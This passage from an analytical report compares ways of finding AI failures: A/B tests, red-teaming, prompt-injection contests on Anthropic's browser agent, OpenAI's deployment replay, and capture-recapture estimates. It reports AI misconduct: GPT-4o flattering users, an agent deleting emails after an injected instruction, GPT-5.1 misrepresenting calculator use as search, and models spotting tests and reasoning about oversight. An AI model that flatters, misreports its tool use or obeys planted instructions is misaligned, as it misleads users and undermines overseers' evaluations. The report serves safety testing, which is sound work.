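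As an invented example, suppose the main reward scores an honest reply 0.20 higher than a flattering one. A new thumbs-up reward scores the flattering reply 0.12 higher, and two other changes score it 0.06 and 0.05 higher. Each change passes when tested alone, because the honest reply still has the higher total. Together the changes give the flattering reply 0.23, which is more than the honest reply's 0.20 lead, so training now rewards flattery.

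In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) suspects that OpenAI trained a second model to predict users' ratings, and that this predictor was too easy for GPT-4o to exploit. He adds that a model trained on several rewards will always increase the simplest one. This is informed guesswork, but it fits what Meta found when it trained a chatbot to earn heart reactions from users.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that engineers built many candidates for a new version of ChatGPT and tried a handful on users. Users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. HH did well both in A/B tests and on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which don't involve users.

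Like Lovable, OpenAI had staff run "vibe checks" on each model. OpenAI says some testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If their account is right, OpenAI dismissed a specific warning, which would be harder to defend than dismissing a vague one.

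OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI's safety tests mostly concerned malicious users, and its tests for false statements and deception were used to track progress and could not block a launch. Without a test to resolve the conflict between good metrics and the testers' doubts, OpenAI relied on the metrics.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that the updated model also endorsed harmful and delusional statements. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update.

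A slower rollout would have helped. OpenAI needed about two days of ordinary use to recognise the problem, but by then everyone had the update. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so releasing the update to even 1% of them first would have provided 5 million testers.

OpenAI restored a version called GG, which was one of the "last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose gains in maths, science and coding. A company that relies on a rollback should therefore run any new test on the old version too, since the fault may have started there.

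### Which promises OpenAI kept

OpenAI has carried out the main testing reforms it promised in May 2025. In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy on conversations resembling real use, and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so part of the improvement may come from the model learning to get better scores rather than becoming less sycophantic.

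In October 2025, OpenAI created tests for emotional reliance and mental health, which it has since made a standard part of its pre-release safety review. The tests are an improvement, although thezvi objects that they measure whether an answer breaks OpenAI's rules, not whether it helps the user.

OpenAI has also mostly kept its promise to announce small updates. Its release notes mention even minor changes of tone, such as a March 2026 update that reduced teasers like "You'll never believe…". OpenAI also promised to list known limitations, but few of the 2026 entries do. The notes also record that on January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened ChatGPT's thinking time because users seemed to prefer faster replies, and accidentally shortened the "Extended" setting as well. It restored that setting on February 4, more than three weeks later.

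OpenAI said only that it planned an opt-in alpha phase "in some cases", and it may have run one privately, but there is no public sign of one. Its release notes from mid-May 2025 to August 2026 don't mention an alpha phase. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*, describes early access for a "small group of trusted partners", but OpenAI limited this to selected organisations and excluded individual users. OpenAI announced a version of the model retuned for everyday conversation in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), on the same day that Plus and Pro subscribers could start using it. TestingCatalog once spotted a list of "Alpha models" in ChatGPT, but it soon vanished and seems to have appeared by accident.

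Outsiders can't easily check the most important promise, which was to block a launch over bad behaviour even when the A/B results look good, because a blocked launch leaves no public record. There is also still pressure to attract more users. In October 2025, after some users complained that GPT-5 was cold, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one of the goals he linked to was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

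### How many sessions an A/B test needs

A small A/B test can miss a harmful change even when the company measures the right thing. For example, it might not detect that a new version of an agent raises the share of sessions that end badly from 1.0% to 1.1%. If the agent handles a million sessions a day, that increase means 1,000 more bad outcomes every day.

By the usual standards, a test should have no more than a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of sessions needed in each group is approximately:

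*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. With rates of 0.010 and 0.011, this gives:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.01088) ÷ 0.000001 ≈ 163,000

With 163,000 sessions in each group, the company should expect about 1,630 bad outcomes from the old version and 1,793 from the new one. Chance typically shifts the gap between the groups by about 58, so the test will usually detect a gap of 163. With only 10,000 sessions in each group, the expected counts are 100 and 110, and chance typically shifts that gap of 10 by about 14. The test would then detect the rise only about 11% of the time.

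| Rate with the old version | Rate with the new version | Sessions or users needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 2.0% | 2,300 |
| 1.0% | 1.1% | 163,000 |
| 0.07% | 0.14% | 34,000 |
| 0.07% | 0.077% | 2.4 million |
| 0.01% | 0.011% | 16 million |

Halving the difference between the two rates roughly quadruples the sample needed, because the formula divides by the square of that difference. These figures assume that the company can recognise every bad outcome. If it counts only complaints, and users complain about 5% of bad outcomes, detecting a rise in the rate of bad outcomes from 1.0% to 1.1% takes 3.3 million sessions in each group instead of 163,000. The test needs even more sessions if each user contributes several.

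### Rare and late harm

The 0.07% in the table comes from OpenAI, which estimated after GPT-5's release that this share of ChatGPT users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. An update that made such cases 10% more common would affect 56,000 more people, but an A/B test would need nearly 5 million users across its two groups to detect the increase reliably.

Most companies other than OpenAI couldn't run a test that large. But a large sample wouldn't have exposed the flattery problem in the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI's A/B tests measured ratings, preferences and usage, which flattery improves.

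A one-week test can't detect harm that takes longer to appear, however many people take part. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

Frequent use isn't a reliable measure of long-term satisfaction either. Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused this, since lonely people may talk to ChatGPT more. But a company that measures success by daily return visits would count these users among its best results.

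One way to detect harm that appears late is to leave a random 1% of users on the old version for several months after everyone else has moved, then compare the two groups on refunds, corrections and cancellations. This delays the improvement for the 1%, and engineers have to maintain both versions.

Creating a dangerous situation is usually a better way to test for rare harm than waiting for one to arise. The company could give the spreadsheet agent 500 ambiguous deletion requests instead of hoping that enough users make one during the test. It would still need real sessions to measure how often users make such requests.

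### A customer-service agent that must pass offline first

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter release process at Keeta, a food-delivery service owned by the Chinese company Meituan. Keeta's customer-service agent handles missing items, late deliveries and refunds in seven countries and regions. Keeta wanted to replace the agent's model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with a smaller one of its own. It trained the first version on past conversations, then made five updates, each based on the previous version's failures.

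Every new version has to pass the following checks:

1. It handles 559 simulated cases, which stay the same for every version under comparison. A case passes only if the agent takes the required steps, does nothing forbidden and leaves the order in the right state. A refund counts only if the simulated system carried it out, whatever the agent told the customer.
2. An inspection of the same conversations looks for other faults, such as poor wording or a breach of policy. The share with a confirmed fault is the "bad case" rate.
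3. The combined score must at least equal that of the version in use. The score is ½ × [percentage of cases passed + (100 − bad-case rate)].
4. The new version then serves some real customers while GPT-5.4 serves the rest. The main measure is the share of ratings with four or five stars.
5. A person approves the release, and the previous version remains available.

The failures that Keeta uses for training never appear in the test. This matters because a model could otherwise pass by memorising the repairs.

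| Version | Simulated cases passed | Bad-case rate | Combined score | Live satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.0% | 6.42% | 93.29 | −4.57 points |
| 1 | 93.1% | 4.35% | 94.39 | −8.02 |
| 2 | 94.6% | 4.72% | 94.93 | −4.87 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 4.47% | 95.42 | −3.13 |
| 4 | 95.2% | 4.11% | 95.53 | +0.34 |
| 5 | 94.1% | 1.97% | 96.07 | +1.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 4.60% | 96.10 | |

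The combined score rose with every update, but results with customers didn't always improve. Version 1 beat version 0 offline, yet fell further behind GPT-5.4 with customers than version 0 had. Customers gave few ratings, so this may be chance, but the mismatch is a good reason to keep the live comparison. The rules don't specify how poor a live result must be to stop a version. Versions 0 to 3 all did worse than GPT-5.4 with customers, and each still became the starting point for the next version.

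Jiang and colleagues conclude that the last two versions reached parity with GPT-5.4, but the evidence is weak. Neither difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.85 and *p* = 0.47), but that doesn't show that there was no difference. Working back from the second p-value suggests that version 5 could plausibly be anywhere from 3 points worse to 6 points better than GPT-5.4. A company should decide beforehand how large a loss in performance it would accept, and switch only if the plausible range excludes a loss that large. This is especially important when the company has a reason to want the switch, as it does here, because full replacement would cut the cost per order by 70.5%.

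A combined score also lets a gain on one measure offset a loss on the other. Version 5 failed about six more simulated cases than version 4 but had about twelve fewer bad cases. Whether that is an improvement depends on which failures hurt customers more, and the formula weights them equally. Still, using both measures prevented the worse mistake of judging a model by its bad-case rate alone. A model that Keeta trained by another method had a bad-case rate of only 1.88% because it handed conversations to a human in the first turn, but it passed just 15.1% of the simulated cases, and its combined score was 56.61.

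### How much an expert's doubt should count

Many readers of OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o episode thought the testers should have prevailed. Willison thinks the biggest mistake was trusting evaluations and A/B tests over the testers. Lambert quotes Jeff Bezos's view that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right, because the company is measuring the wrong thing. OpenAI now says it should have paid closer attention to the testers.

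But Lambert also explains why the decision was hard. New models often feel strange, and testers can talk themselves into thinking a model is good or bad. OpenAI also had perhaps hundreds of encouraging measurements to weigh against the testers' impressions. Staff may also experience the model differently from ordinary users. And when a company holds back a good update, users miss the improvements. Lambert wonders whether the withdrawn model might have been a better assistant for most purposes, and bad only for personal reflection and debate.

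Some invented numbers help show when testers' doubts should outweigh the reasons to release an update. Suppose 10 of every 100 updates have a serious hidden fault. Testers feel uneasy about 7 of those 10 and 18 of the 90 sound updates. An update that makes testers uneasy therefore has a 28% chance (7 of 25) of having a serious fault.

Suppose the update also does well in an A/B test. If the suspected fault is one that users dislike, such as freezing, perhaps only 20% of faulty updates would do well, compared with 80% of sound ones. The chance of a fault falls to about 9%, and the company can reasonably go ahead. But if the suspected fault is flattery, perhaps 90% of faulty updates would do well, so the chance of a fault rises slightly, to 30%. Favourable user data should outweigh an expert's doubt only if users would notice the suspected fault and dislike it. OpenAI's testers were worried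 about something that users were likely to enjoy, so the A/B results were almost no evidence against their concern.

False alarms do more harm when a company releases updates more often. In this example, testers' doubts would delay 18 sound updates in every 100. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so false alarms would delay about one sound update a year, which is a small loss. Cursor can release a new model every five hours. If its testers raised false alarms at the same rate and could stop a release, they would block a sound version nearly every day, and Cursor would soon ignore them. A company that releases this often needs to turn its experts' concerns into automatic tests.

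That is also the best response when testers doubt a single release. They should write down what bothers them, and someone should then build a test for it. With HH, a team could have written a set of bad business ideas and counted how often each version praised them. To detect a rise from 10% to 30%, the formula above gives about 60 prompts per version, which would take an afternoon. The A/B test needed far more sessions because it had to detect a small change in a rare outcome, whereas this test measures the suspected fault directly.

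A tester's doubt should therefore be enough to delay a launch for a few days, but not to block it forever. If the testers can't find a test where the new version does worse, the company can release it to 1% of users and ask the same testers to read a random sample of the results.

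## Comparing outside feedback with internal red-teaming

Most complaints come from ordinary work that went wrong, whereas red-teamers cause failures deliberately. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury et al., 2025) sensibly suggests using red-teaming to identify failures and field testing to find out how common they are in regular use.

| | Internal red-teaming | Outside feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Make the agent fail in ways that would matter | Learn where the agent fails people in their own work |
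| Access | Unreleased versions, full traces, and safeguards that staff can switch off | The released product, with users' own accounts, files and habits |
| Failures found | Attacks, leaks, dangerous actions and whatever else staff think to try | Misread requests, annoying habits and faults that depend on unusual set-ups |
| Estimating frequency | Poor, because staff choose cases for being difficult | Poor from complaints alone, better with random audits |
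| Rare, severe harm | Good if staff can imagine it, because they can create the situation | Poor, because few users meet it and some never find out |
| Cost | Skilled staff and computing | Little per session, but users suffer the failures |
| Timing | Before release, often within days | Only once some users have the agent, then for as long as they use it |

A red-teamer who gets an agent to delete an inbox loses only test data, but a user who reports the same failure has usually lost real email. This is a good reason to look for severe failures internally first, even though users would eventually find some of them.

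Staff have blind spots too. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's engineers struggled to reproduce faults that Claude Code's customers ran into every day. Some testers resemble both outside users and internal red-teamers. The OpenAI staff who thought the sycophantic GPT-4o felt slightly off, for example, had insiders' access but used the model much as a customer would.

### The Claude for Chrome pilot

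Anthropic used both methods on Claude for Chrome (since renamed Claude in Chrome), an extension that lets Claude read pages, click buttons and fill in forms in the user's browser. The main danger was prompt injection, such as an instruction hidden in a web page. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome*, from August 2025, reports that red-teamers tried 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. With the agent allowed to act without asking for approval, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one, Claude deleted the user's emails after reading a fake security notice, sent by email, with instructions to delete messages.

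Anthropic then improved the agent's standing instructions, blocked some high-risk kinds of website and began adding classifiers that look for suspicious instructions. With the new safeguards, the attacks' success rate fell to 11.2%. On a separate set of four attack types that exist only in browsers, such as text in an invisible form field, it fell from 35.7% to 0%.

Willison (2025) called 11.2% a "catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that it was wise to release such an agent without complete protection. He also noted that Anthropic didn't recommend running it without approvals. By default, the agent asked before taking risky actions such as making a purchase, though users of Claude Code approve almost all of its requests for permission.

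Anthropic next invited 1,000 Max plan subscribers as testers. It argued that internal tests can't reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit or the way malicious content appears in practice. It asked for people who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and had no safety-critical or otherwise sensitive set-ups. It also advised them to start with trusted sites and avoid financial, legal and medical ones.

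These precautions were right, but they made the pilot less likely to reveal the attacks that would do the most harm. Even without the precautions, 1,000 testers might have reported nothing. Suppose each did five browsing tasks a day for 90 days, and one task in 10,000 encountered an attack. In 450,000 tasks, they would encounter about 45 attacks, and about five would succeed. If users noticed one in five of those and reported half of what they noticed, Anthropic would receive half a report on average. Its red-teamers got about 14 successes from only 123 cases.

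Users may also see no sign of an attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) points out that people tend to see only an agent's final response, and an attack can cause harm without showing up there.

Anthropic has published more about the features testers wanted than about any attacks they encountered. During the pilot, it added scheduled tasks and multi-tab work, and improved navigation on common sites. It opened the extension to all Max subscribers on November 24, 2025. On December 18, it extended access to its other paid plans and added the most requested feature, integration with Claude Code.

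In November, Anthropic also attributed its stronger defences to training against simulated attacks, better classifiers and expert human red-teamers, who it said consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks. It named no attack or unsafe action that the 1,000 testers had found. They may have found some, because Anthropic now lists "real-world monitoring" among the sources of the attacks it trains on. But outsiders can't tell whether the pilot revealed anything that internal tests had missed.

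### How the browser agent's defences stand now

The extension is now available on every paid plan and can act without asking for approval each time. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes three layers of defence. Anthropic trains the model on a growing library of attacks, and separate detectors scan each page or email before Claude acts on it. A classifier then compares each planned action with what the user asked for. The table compares the latest results with the earlier ones.

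| Test | Model | Success rate without the safeguards | Success rate with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123 cases, August 2025 | Not stated | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Four browser-specific attack types, August 2025 | Not stated | 35.7% | 0% |
| Automated attacker that adapts, November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Attacks from professional red-teamers, 2026 | Opus 4.5, with the safeguards of November 2025 | 17.6% | 16.7% |
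| Attacks from professional red-teamers, 2026 | Opus 5, with current safeguards | 3.8% | 0% |

Anthropic retired its first test once no attack in it succeeded against the newest models, and replaced it with a harder one. With the best safeguards of November 2025, 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 on the old test and 16.7% on the new one, where the rate was only slightly higher without safeguards. The tests also differed in settings and scoring, but stronger attacks probably explain most of the gap. A low success rate can therefore mean either that the agent is secure or that the attacks are out of date.

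With current safeguards, no attack on the harder test succeeded against Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Attacks on Fable 5 succeeded 0.3% of the time, and Anthropic found that all of the successes were in low-severity scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 also failed in each of 129 other browser scenarios. This is a large improvement. But even if those 129 were a random sample of the scenarios the agent will face, the rule of three would only show that attacks can succeed in fewer than about 2.3% of them. Even that bound may not hold in practice, because real attackers will look for scenarios that Anthropic left out.

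Testing whether a model follows hidden instructions can also miss faults in the extension itself. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Koi Security, found a flaw that let any website send Claude instructions as if the user had typed them. Training a model to be wary of instructions in web pages gives little protection here, because these instructions don't seem to come from a web page.

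In July 2026, another security company, Manifold Security, described two more flaws in the extension, which it had reported through Anthropic's bug bounty. TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'* reports Manifold's finding that the vulnerable code had not changed in eight updates. According to Techlicious, Anthropic had closed both reports, saying that an internal report already covered one flaw and that nothing outside its own systems could reach the other. Independent researchers dispute the second claim. Staff and outsiders had both found the flaw in the internal report, and it was still in the product, so more testing of either kind would not have helped.

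### Contests, bounties and hired attackers

Companies can also use outside red-teamers. Like internal ones, they search for failures on purpose, but they bring ideas and habits from outside the company.

| Method | What the company pays for | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid external red-teaming | Specialists' time | Skilled people can test an unreleased version in depth | Few people take part, within an agreed scope |
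| Public attack contest | Prizes | Many people try very different attacks | People attack whatever earns points |
| Bug bounty | Each accepted report | People can test the real product, including the software around the model | The company can't control what people test or when |

The security company Gray Swan runs contests in which people try to hijack AI agents. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that in one contest, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models and succeeded against every model. They had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user, so they were looking for failures that user feedback would miss.

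Contests can supply a company with tests for future versions. The contest paper, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describes a set of 2,679 successful attacks covering 41 kinds of harmful behaviour. Gray Swan gives each participating company its own attack data and gives government institutes in the UK and the US the full data. It does not publish most of the attacks.

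Such tests need frequent updates. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic uses a newer version with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 on 0.1% of first attempts and 1.0% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 24–53% for most other companies' models. The 15-attempt rate for the older Opus 5 was 4.8%, although The Decoder had reported 2.0% when Anthropic released it. Some test settings had changed since then, but Gray Swan had also added 670 attacks from newer contests.

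The results also depend on the attacker. Gray Swan built a program that improves its attacks through practice, and it succeeded at least once in 38 of 40 coding scenarios against Fable 5.1. Extra detectors reduced this only to 36. The program had practised on the same 40 scenarios and got 200 attempts at each, advantages that real attackers rarely have. Without the detectors, all its successes came when a safety filter had passed the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. The same switch would happen for users of Fable 5.1, so the company is right to count these attacks.

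Prizes attract many attacks for little money. In a 2025 contest with the UK AI Security Institute, Gray Swan (2025) paid $171,800 for 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000 succeeded. That is less than $3 per success, but the figure excludes staff and computing costs, and many successful attacks use much the same idea.

Finding a new flaw can take much longer. SC Media describes a public bug bounty for Claude Fable 5 in which people made about 100,000 attempts, over an estimated 1,000 hours, to find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to break its own rules. They found none that worked universally and two that worked for a particular task.

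According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection and other developers are sponsoring a newer, three-week public bounty on agents in the harnesses that customers use. This is a sensible change, because a contest in an artificial setting is unlikely to reveal faults like those in Anthropic's browser extension.

None of these methods replaces feedback from ordinary users. An attacker has no reason to report that the spreadsheet agent deletes whole rows when an honest customer asks it to "clear" some bookings.

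### Why an attack rate isn't a failure rate

A user's risk is the chance of meeting an attack multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. Red-teaming estimates only the chance of success, and only for the attacks that red-teamers chose. An attack success rate of 11.2% therefore doesn't mean that 11.2% of users will be successfully attacked.

Even the second number depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical computer interface succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time with 200. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of succeeding, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 79%. The agent was probably easy to attack in some scenarios and much harder in others. A company would learn more from a list of the easy scenarios than from either percentage.

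*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often compare attack success rates that measure different things. It likens this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. Two rates are comparable only if they refer to the same kinds of harm and attacker, and if the judge deciding which attacks succeeded is accurate enough. By this standard, subtracting Anthropic's 2026 rates from its 2025 rates would not show how much safer the browser agent has become. Running the old and new versions against the same fresh attacks would be fairer.

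### Replaying real conversations through an unreleased model

In June 2026, OpenAI published a method for estimating how often a new model will misbehave before anyone uses it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls it Deployment Simulation. It works as follows:

1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations with an older model and removes identifying details.
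2. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and the unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI hasn't seen before.
4. A model checks every reply for known kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tools. The share of replies with each kind becomes the forecast.
5. After the release, OpenAI makes the same checks on real conversations and compares the results with the forecast.

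The method uses users' traffic rather than their complaints, so it can find failures that nobody noticed or reported, and it includes conversations that left the user happy. The sample is still selective. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that the main study left out people who had opted out of training, business customers, developers using the API, Codex users and every conversation with an attached file. Much of the work people give to agents falls into those groups.

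OpenAI tested the replay method on about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. Williams and colleagues compared this method with OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the rate of a category of forbidden content changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, while the usual test did so in 7.

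For GPT-5.4, the replay's forecasts were no more accurate on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The replay was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially, but a company doesn't know beforehand which categories those will be.

The method's best result was detecting "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 had learned to use its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. A user who got the right sum had no reason to complain. Williams and colleagues later found the behaviour by replaying old conversations through GPT-5.1, so the audit would have alerted OpenAI before the release. It was the only new kind of misbehaviour they knew of in that period, so the result is weak evidence of how many others the audit would catch.

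Forecasting how often calculator hacking would happen was harder. For GPT-5.4, the replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product. They have since fixed one probable cause, but an error this large could easily mislead a company deciding whether to release a model.

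OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Red-teamers can look for such a failure directly if they can imagine it.

The replay also tests only one reply at a time, and only on requests that people were already making to the old model. If the spreadsheet agent could also send invoices, replaying old conversations would reveal little about how it would misuse that new ability.

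### Replaying an agent's work

Agents are harder to replay because their actions can change live systems. An unreleased agent with access to those systems could leak data or delete files during the test. OpenAI therefore had another model simulate the tools. It used this method on about 120,000 of its employees' Codex runs with GPT-5.4 to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave.

The model simulating the tools had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of online services. To test the simulation's realism, OpenAI showed GPT-5.4 a real run and a simulated one and asked which was real. GPT-5.4 chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulating model lacked these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

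Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's runs through GPT-5.4 and found rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones. For GPT-5.5, they forecast more misbehaviour in most categories but don't report whether the forecast was right. The trial relied on OpenAI employees, whose coding requests are probably clearer than most customers'. The trial shows that a company can simulate an agent's tools convincingly, but not yet that it can forecast how often the agent will fail its customers.

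Outsiders have a harder time forecasting failure rates because they can't get recent private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated the replay with 100,000 chats from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were usually within about a factor of three of the true rate. But for the six kinds of failure most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or finished work, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the others. An outside evaluator would need a newer public collection that includes agents' tool calls.

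### Whether models recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a customer. Williams and colleagues measured how often this could happen with GPT-5.2. They gave separate copies of the model a finished conversation and asked whether it came from real use or a test. They also checked the original model's reasoning for thoughts that someone might be overseeing or judging it.

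| Source of the conversation | Labelled as a test | Contained reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed real conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming, such as sabotage or deception | Nearly 100% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 29% |
| A private question-answering test | 98.9% | 0.8% |

GPT-5.2 recognised almost every conventional test, mostly from obvious features such as exam-style questions. But recognising a test when asked doesn't mean acting on that knowledge, and the model rarely thought about oversight while working on the private question-answering test. The tests for scheming and reward hacking are more worrying, because the model often thought about oversight during them, and a second check suggested that these thoughts frequently affected its decisions.

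Replayed conversations looked about as natural to GPT-5.2 as real ones, which is a strong argument for building tests from them. But GPT-5.2 was released in December 2025, and newer models may detect differences it missed. A company should therefore repeat the measurement for each release and be more cautious about good results when a model recognizes tests more often.

Outside testers can create the same problem. When GPT-5.2 mistook real conversations for tests, the users were often informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. A tester who gives a new agent a neat puzzle may therefore see how it behaves in tests rather than in ordinary use. Testers should use their own unfinished, badly organised work where it is safe to do so.

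### Estimating how many failures both groups missed

If red-teamers and users search separately, a company can use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many kinds of failure remain undiscovered. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. For example, they mark some fish, release them, and check what share of a later catch is marked.

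Suppose red-teamers find 40 kinds of failure and users find 25, with 10 in common. The red-teamers found 10 of the users' 25, or 40%. If the users' list is a fair sample of all the failures, the red-teamers found about 40% of those too. Since they found 40, there must be about 100 in all:

Estimated total = red-teamers' failures × users' failures ÷ failures in common = 40 × 25 ÷ 10 = 100

Together the groups found 40 + 25 − 10 = 55, which leaves about 45 that neither found. Because the groups had only 10 in common, chance alone makes this estimate rough. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 60 to 130 for the total, or about 5 to 75 that neither group found.

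The bigger problem is that the formula assumes users are equally likely to find a failure whether or not red-teamers found it. This is usually false, because red-teamers and users look for different things. In the first row below, the agent has 50 security failures and 50 everyday ones. Red-teamers find 32 of the security failures and 8 of the everyday ones, while users find 5 and 20. In the second row, 30 failures are obvious and 70 are obscure. Red-teamers find 26 of the obvious ones and 14 of the obscure ones, while users find 18 and 7.

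| Situation | True total | Expected number in common | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The groups look for different things | 100 | 6.4 | 156 |
| Both groups find the obvious failures | 100 | 17 | 59 |

When the groups specialise, their findings overlap little and the estimate is too high. The estimate is too low when both find the obvious failures, because their findings then overlap a lot. An estimate that is too low is more dangerous. The groups have found 48 failures between them, so the company would think that only 11 remained when there were really 52.

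Both effects can occur together, so a company can't assume that its estimates are always too high or always too low. It can reduce the errors by estimating each kind of failure separately. In the first row, this gives 32 × 5 ÷ 3.2 = 50 security failures and 8 × 20 ÷ 3.2 = 50 everyday ones, which is correct. But each estimate then depends on about three shared findings, and one more or fewer would change it greatly.

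No adjustment can account for failures that neither group could have found. If another 50 failures appear only after six months of use, they won't change the estimate from a one-month trial. Hidden prompt injections have a similar effect because users can hardly ever report them.

To use the method, a company has to keep the two groups apart until both have finished, and record duplicates. Anthropic, for example, closed one of the Chrome reports because an internal report covered the same flaw, and the formula depends on counting such overlaps. The company should also decide beforehand what counts as the same failure. If it groups every wrong deletion together, the lists will overlap more and the estimate will fall, although the agent is no safer.

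Capture-recapture is therefore most useful as a warning. If the groups found almost none of the same failures, the company probably has many more to find, or its groups are searching in different places, and either is a reason to keep looking. A large overlap is much weaker evidence that the company can stop. The estimate also counts every failure equally, whether it is a clumsy greeting or a leaked bank statement.

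### Comparing both methods on one agent

No published study seems to have given the same version of an agent to red-teamers and ordinary users and then compared everything they found. Companies may have done this privately. Anthropic's Chrome pilot came close, but the company published detailed results only for the red-teaming. OpenAI's replay study compares difficult prompts with ordinary conversations, but neither are user reports.

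A direct comparison would be fairly simple to run. The company could freeze one version of the agent for a month, give it to both groups and keep their reports separate. Reviewers who didn't know the source of each report could then remove duplicates and score the rest for severity. The company should count staff hours and harm to users as well as failures, since a report that took little staff time may have come from a customer who lost a day's work.

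A team comparing outside feedback with red-teaming results should also audit a random sample of user sessions. When only the red-teamers reported a failure, the audit can help show whether it never happened to users or happened without anyone noticing.
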